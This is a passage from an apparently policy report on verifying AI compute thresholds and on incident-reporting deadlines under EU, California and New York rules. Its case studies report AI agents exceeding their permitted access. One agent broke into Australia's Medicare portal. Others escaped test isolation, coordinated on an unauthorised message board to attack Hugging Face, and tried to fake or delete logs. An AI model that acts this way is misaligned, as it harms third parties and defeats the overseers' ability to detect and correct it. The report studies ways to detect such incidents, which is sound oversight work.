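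If detection took a day, the regulator would still have almost the whole training run to investigate and step in. But the data were all simulated. Kimpson and colleagues used published measurements to model training power, but they had to build their own model of ordinary use and have not checked it against a real facility. Real data centres may produce more false alarms, since some innocent work also has a regular rhythm.

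A regulator also can't use the method to determine whether a run has passed 10^25 FLOP. It would work best at a site where the operator has declared that no large training takes place. At a leading developer's main training site, the alarm would be on most of the time for legitimate reasons.

Total electricity use is only a rough measure of how much computing took place. A 10^25 FLOP run would take about 4.6% of the computing that a site with 70,000 chips does in 90 days, so a 5% error in the electricity accounts would be enough to hide it. Regulators would need chip records or some other way to establish the size of a run.

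### Cost, secrecy and an ageing threshold

Some checks cost far more than others. Reviewing ten companies' records, or putting meters on known data centres, costs much less than replacing chips that lack secure logging. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a network to check where chips are would cost less than $1 million over several years. Baker and colleagues warn that some checks would also need separate computers, secured by both sides, to analyse the evidence.

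The need for secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. A developer's models, code and training data are valuable, and a regulator that collected copies would become a target for thieves. Baker and colleagues recommend using methods that confirm a fact without revealing the underlying data, and checking only computing that uses thousands of chips for months. They also warn that verification could concentrate power, particularly if the same equipment can shut chips down. Power meters reveal much less than copies of a model would, which is a good reason to try them first even though they can be used to check less.

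The threshold may become outdated. Ansari reports that the computing power used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in 20 months, and a fixed threshold that once covered a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold regularly, and Ansari notes that they also favour raising it to 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission is reviewing the current threshold.

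Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports but do nothing about dangerous models that need less training. Better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and developers can improve a model in ways that the training total doesn't include. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that using a single number departs from the Act's principle of treating different technologies alike.

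A threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, because it is simple and developers can apply it in advance. The Commission can correct for some of the models the threshold misclassifies, by accepting a developer's argument that a large model is safe or by designating a smaller one. But developers don't have to notify the Commission about a model below the threshold, so it has to learn of the danger some other way, such as from its scientific panel or a whistleblower.

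## Checking reports of AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, for example by breaking into another organisation's computers. A developer can report a training run before it starts, but it usually learns of an incident only after it happens. Where rules set a reporting deadline, the time runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that takes two months to notice a break-in can still report it on time.

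### The notification clocks

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but doesn't set a deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the Act, does set deadlines in days. Its text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

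| Rule | Trigger | Time allowed | Clock starts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the developer learns that its model was involved | Voluntary; supports the duty above |
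| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same | Same |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery | 1 January 2026 |
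| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | When the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act has separate reporting deadlines for AI systems in high-risk uses. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the deadlines are 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, ten days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements.

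All the fixed deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, but the exact wording affects how long it can wait to report. California doesn't define "discovering" an incident, so a developer might argue that it hadn't discovered one until it finished investigating. New York's clock starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal finding. Under the EU code, the clock doesn't start until the developer learns that its own model was involved, even if it already knows about the harm, such as an attack on a hospital.

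A regulator may also find it hard to tell whether a report was on time, because none of the three reporting regimes requires a report to include the date of discovery. The EU code requires the start and end dates of the incident, and the two states require its date. A regulator can use these to calculate the total time from incident to report, but not how much of it passed before the developer knew. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), the Commission's form follows the code's list. Adding the date of discovery would take developers almost no work, and New York's regulator has the power to require more information by regulation.

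#### Incidents that nobody has to report

California and New York define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. The definition covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
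- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion normally falls outside all of these unless it involves deceiving the developer. Even then, the developer first judges whether the catastrophic risk has materially increased. A regulator that sees only the reports can't check cases where the developer decided it had not.

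The EU code is broader because it lists cyberattacks without requiring injury. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, excludes attacks on AI systems by outsiders, so an outsider's theft of model weights would count under the code but not in that study. Incident totals from different sources are therefore not comparable.

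California and New York set small fines for failing to report an incident, and these apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. If a developer thinks a hidden incident has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $100,000, which it could easily prefer to the bad publicity. With the same chance of discovery, a company with $500 million in revenue would face an expected fine of $1.5 million at the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover.

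### How long the 2026 cases took

In 2026, three leading developers disclosed or confirmed incidents involving their own AI systems. The table shows separately when each developer found out, when it told the victim or a government, and when the public learned.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim or government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
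| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July for the attack, late July for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on itself three days after the attack ended. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how the company traced the attack to its own agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. During internal cybersecurity tests, the agents had got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI identified its agents as the source nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

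The Anthropic breaches also happened during tests. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that three of the company's models had broken into real organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. If the earliest breach was in April, the public learned of it between 91 and 120 days later. The Google incident took between 93 and 152 days to become public. Outsiders cannot tell from the published dates whether the companies were slow to notice the incidents or slow to disclose them.

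Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's finding may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records. If so, one company's incident helped expose another's. GTE's disclosure may have had the same effect in the telephone industry. A regulator that hears of a new kind of incident could ask every large developer to search for similar ones.

The attack that the victim noticed itself became public fastest. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and any incidents still undiscovered would have longer lags than these.

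#### The Medicare breach day by day

The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, is the best documented of the four because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then broke into a Medicare statistics portal, where it retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

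| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
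| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, local time, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported it in Australia the next morning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, which was the US date. Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days, but the interval is 83 days when both dates are in the same country's time.

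Up to 54 of those 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. None of the notification deadlines would have shortened that period. The next table shows when the email would have been due under each deadline if it had covered the breach and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Clock | Notice due | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in New York | 15 August | 57 |
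| 5 days, as in the EU code for cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 59 |
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 69 |
| No clock (what happened) | 10 September | 83 |

Replacing California's reporting deadline with New York's would have saved 12 days. If OpenAI had found the break-in within a week and then waited the full 15 days California allows, the government would have known within 22 days of the break-in.

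The exact date of discovery is still uncertain, because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. If OpenAI knew earlier, it noticed the incident sooner but took longer than 29 days to tell anyone. Such uncertainty can make a deadline impossible to enforce. If OpenAI had said only that it learned of the breach in August, a 15-day deadline could have fallen between day 58 and day 88, and the email on day 83 might have been on time.

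OpenAI may not have missed any legal deadline. The breach injured nobody, so it would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, and New York's law had not taken effect. The EU code covers cyberattacks, but a report under it would have gone to Brussels instead of Canberra. Australia had no dedicated AI law, and government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken an existing one, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, relaying reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC.

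### Finding incidents that developers miss or hide

Developers may fail to report an incident because they haven't noticed it, consider it too minor, or want to conceal it. Better monitoring helps most with unnoticed incidents. To catch the others, a regulator needs information that the developer doesn't control.

#### Retained logs

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it could do only because it had kept them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU code must keep incident reports for at least five years. But that duty covers what a developer gathers about incidents, and a break-in that nobody has noticed is recorded only in ordinary logs. According to the code, such information may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer becomes aware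 of an incident.

Random sampling would be almost useless for searching these logs. If five runs in a billion contain a break-in, a random sample of a million runs has a 0.5% chance of including any of them. The developer needs software to screen every run, as data matching does for benefit claims, and people to check the runs it flags.

Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000. A billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms, and a team of 30 would need about four weeks to clear them at half an hour each. If those runs were spread over 100 days and the developer screened them daily, it would get about 100 false alarms a day, which seven people could handle. The total work is the same, but the developer would find a break-in within a day or two instead of months later.

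Logs are also useful only if nobody, including the agents, has altered them. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face case and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the record.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a remedy similar to the signed chip logs described earlier. When an agent sends a message or uses a tool, the system converts its record of the action to a standard format and stores a fingerprint of that record outside the agent's environment, for example on a blockchain. The record itself stays private. If each entry also carries a serial number and the previous entry's fingerprint, deleting an entry leaves a visible gap.

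This would help a regulator check when a developer first had evidence of an incident, since a stored fingerprint proves that the record existed by a certain time. But the fingerprint can't recover an event the system never captured and, like a chip's signature, it doesn't prove the record is true. Brömme presents the design but doesn't test its performance or security.

#### Reports from victims

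Victims can report an incident even if the developer is unwilling to, but they have to notice the intrusion first. Hugging Face noticed within days. No one at Services Australia appears to have noticed the Medicare break-in in the 12 weeks before the email.

A victim may also be unable to tell that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose it was. A regulator could find out by sending the victim's records of suspicious connections to every large developer and requiring each to search its logs for matches. Signatories of the EU code have already committed to look for incidents in media and police reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to tell users and other third parties how to report incidents directly.

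Both American states will accept incident reports from the public. By law, their offices must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. That discretion lets them ignore obvious nonsense, but an overworked office could also use it to neglect the reports most likely to reveal a concealed incident.

Comparing victims' reports with developers' reports can give a rough estimate of how many incidents neither group reported. Suppose victims report 20 AI break-ins in a year, developers report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported 60% of the incidents that victims reported. If they report the same share of all incidents, their 30 reports imply a total of about 50. The two lists together cover 38 incidents, so about 12 are on neither. The real total would probably be higher, because large and easily noticed break-ins are more likely to appear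 on both lists.

#### Employees

Someone inside the company usually knows about an incident before any outsider. California bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the whistleblower monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

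These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who came across a break-in while studying training data might not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law would apply to reports of illegal conduct. That law might not help an employee who reported something like the Medicare breach, because the developer may have broken no law by keeping quiet. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

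In Europe, the experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated, anonymous channel for AI whistleblowers because they thought existing legal protection was inadequate. The Commission has since opened one.

#### Embedded evaluators and annual audits

Outside evaluators working inside a company could see its records continuously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI (September 2026).

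An evaluator with a 30% chance each week of finding a particular incident in the logs would take a little over three weeks on average to find it. A yearly audit that never missed an incident would take six months on average. But the regulator benefits from the evaluator's speed only if the evaluator may report to it directly. Otherwise, the incident is discovered sooner, but the company still decides whether to notify anyone. Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them and who chooses the records they see. The SNAP rules protect reviewers' independence by barring them from checking their own decisions.

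Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. An audit at the end of 2026 would have found the Medicare breach on about day 195, more than three months after OpenAI's email. Annual audits are therefore too slow to give early warning, but they could check whether a developer reports honestly.

Auditors could draw a random sample from the alerts that a developer investigated and closed without telling the regulator. The 59 reviews calculated earlier for a 5% violation rate would also be enough here if one closed alert in 20 should have been reported. Auditors could also compare the discovery dates in a developer's reports with its internal messages. A developer that expected these checks would find it riskier to invent a later date or classify a serious incident as trivial.

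### How short the clock should be

The best argument for a short reporting deadline is that the victim can act on the information sooner. Services Australia took the vulnerable portal offline less than six days after OpenAI's email. If the email had arrived on 15 August and the agency had acted as quickly, the portal would have been offline 26 days earlier. During those 26 days, any other attacker could have used the same weakness. An early warning also gives the victim a better chance of preserving its logs, which Services Australia needed to check OpenAI's account of what the agent had done.

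*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's 72-hour reporting limit as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Developers have some good reasons to want the longer period. After three days, a company may not know how its agent got in or whether it took anything, and a mistaken report could lead the victim to shut down a service unnecessarily. Services Australia took four days after reading the email to confirm the vulnerability was real.

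Short reporting deadlines could also lead to many weak reports, because a developer with no time to investigate may report every suspicion. The experts who drafted the EU code expected it to cover 5 to 15 developers. If each sent 20 reports a year, the AI Office would receive at most 300 a year, or about one each working day. If each forwarded 100 unchecked alerts a day, the office could receive 1,500 a day and might miss the serious ones. A deadline that runs from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as New York's does, gives the developer time to discard obvious false alarms first.

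Another objection is that an incident report may explain how to break into a system that nobody has repaired yet. The security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without the agency's consent. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 and January 2028 respectively. But with such secrecy, other organisations with the same weakness may not hear about it until long after the regulator does.

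A strict reporting deadline that runs from when a company learns of an incident can also discourage it from looking for incidents. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly takes on deadlines and possible fines that it could avoid by not searching. Running the deadline from the incident itself would remove this advantage, but it would punish developers for failing to report incidents they could not reasonably have found. A regulator could instead require regular searches and reduce the fines for incidents found through them, as the EPA does for violations found in systematic audits.

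Reporting rules usually address concerns about premature reports by requiring a brief notice first and the details later. Brömme summarises two EU cybersecurity laws that work this way. Under NIS2, essential and important organisations must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and generally a final report within a month. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of products with digital elements have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities.

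The AI code of practice also requires reports in stages. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model involved and what the developer has done so far. It can leave gaps if the developer points them out. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report and an analysis of the causes within 60 days after that. California and New York require only the initial report and let the developer decide whether to amend it. If a developer there reports before it understands the incident, the regulator may have to ask for the rest.

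OpenAI's email to Services Australia suggests a useful first notice can be short. In it, OpenAI explained how the model had got in, what it had read and what OpenAI had found no sign of, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI may have needed some of the preceding 29 days to establish those facts, but it could probably have sent the address of the portal and the date of the break-in much sooner.

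OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours until the agency's daily check. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not been. The Australian government has set up a taskforce to look for gaps in its reporting laws, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. New York will require each large developer to name three people who can answer the regulator's questions. A developer reporting a break-in needs a similar contact in government, with someone on duty at weekends.
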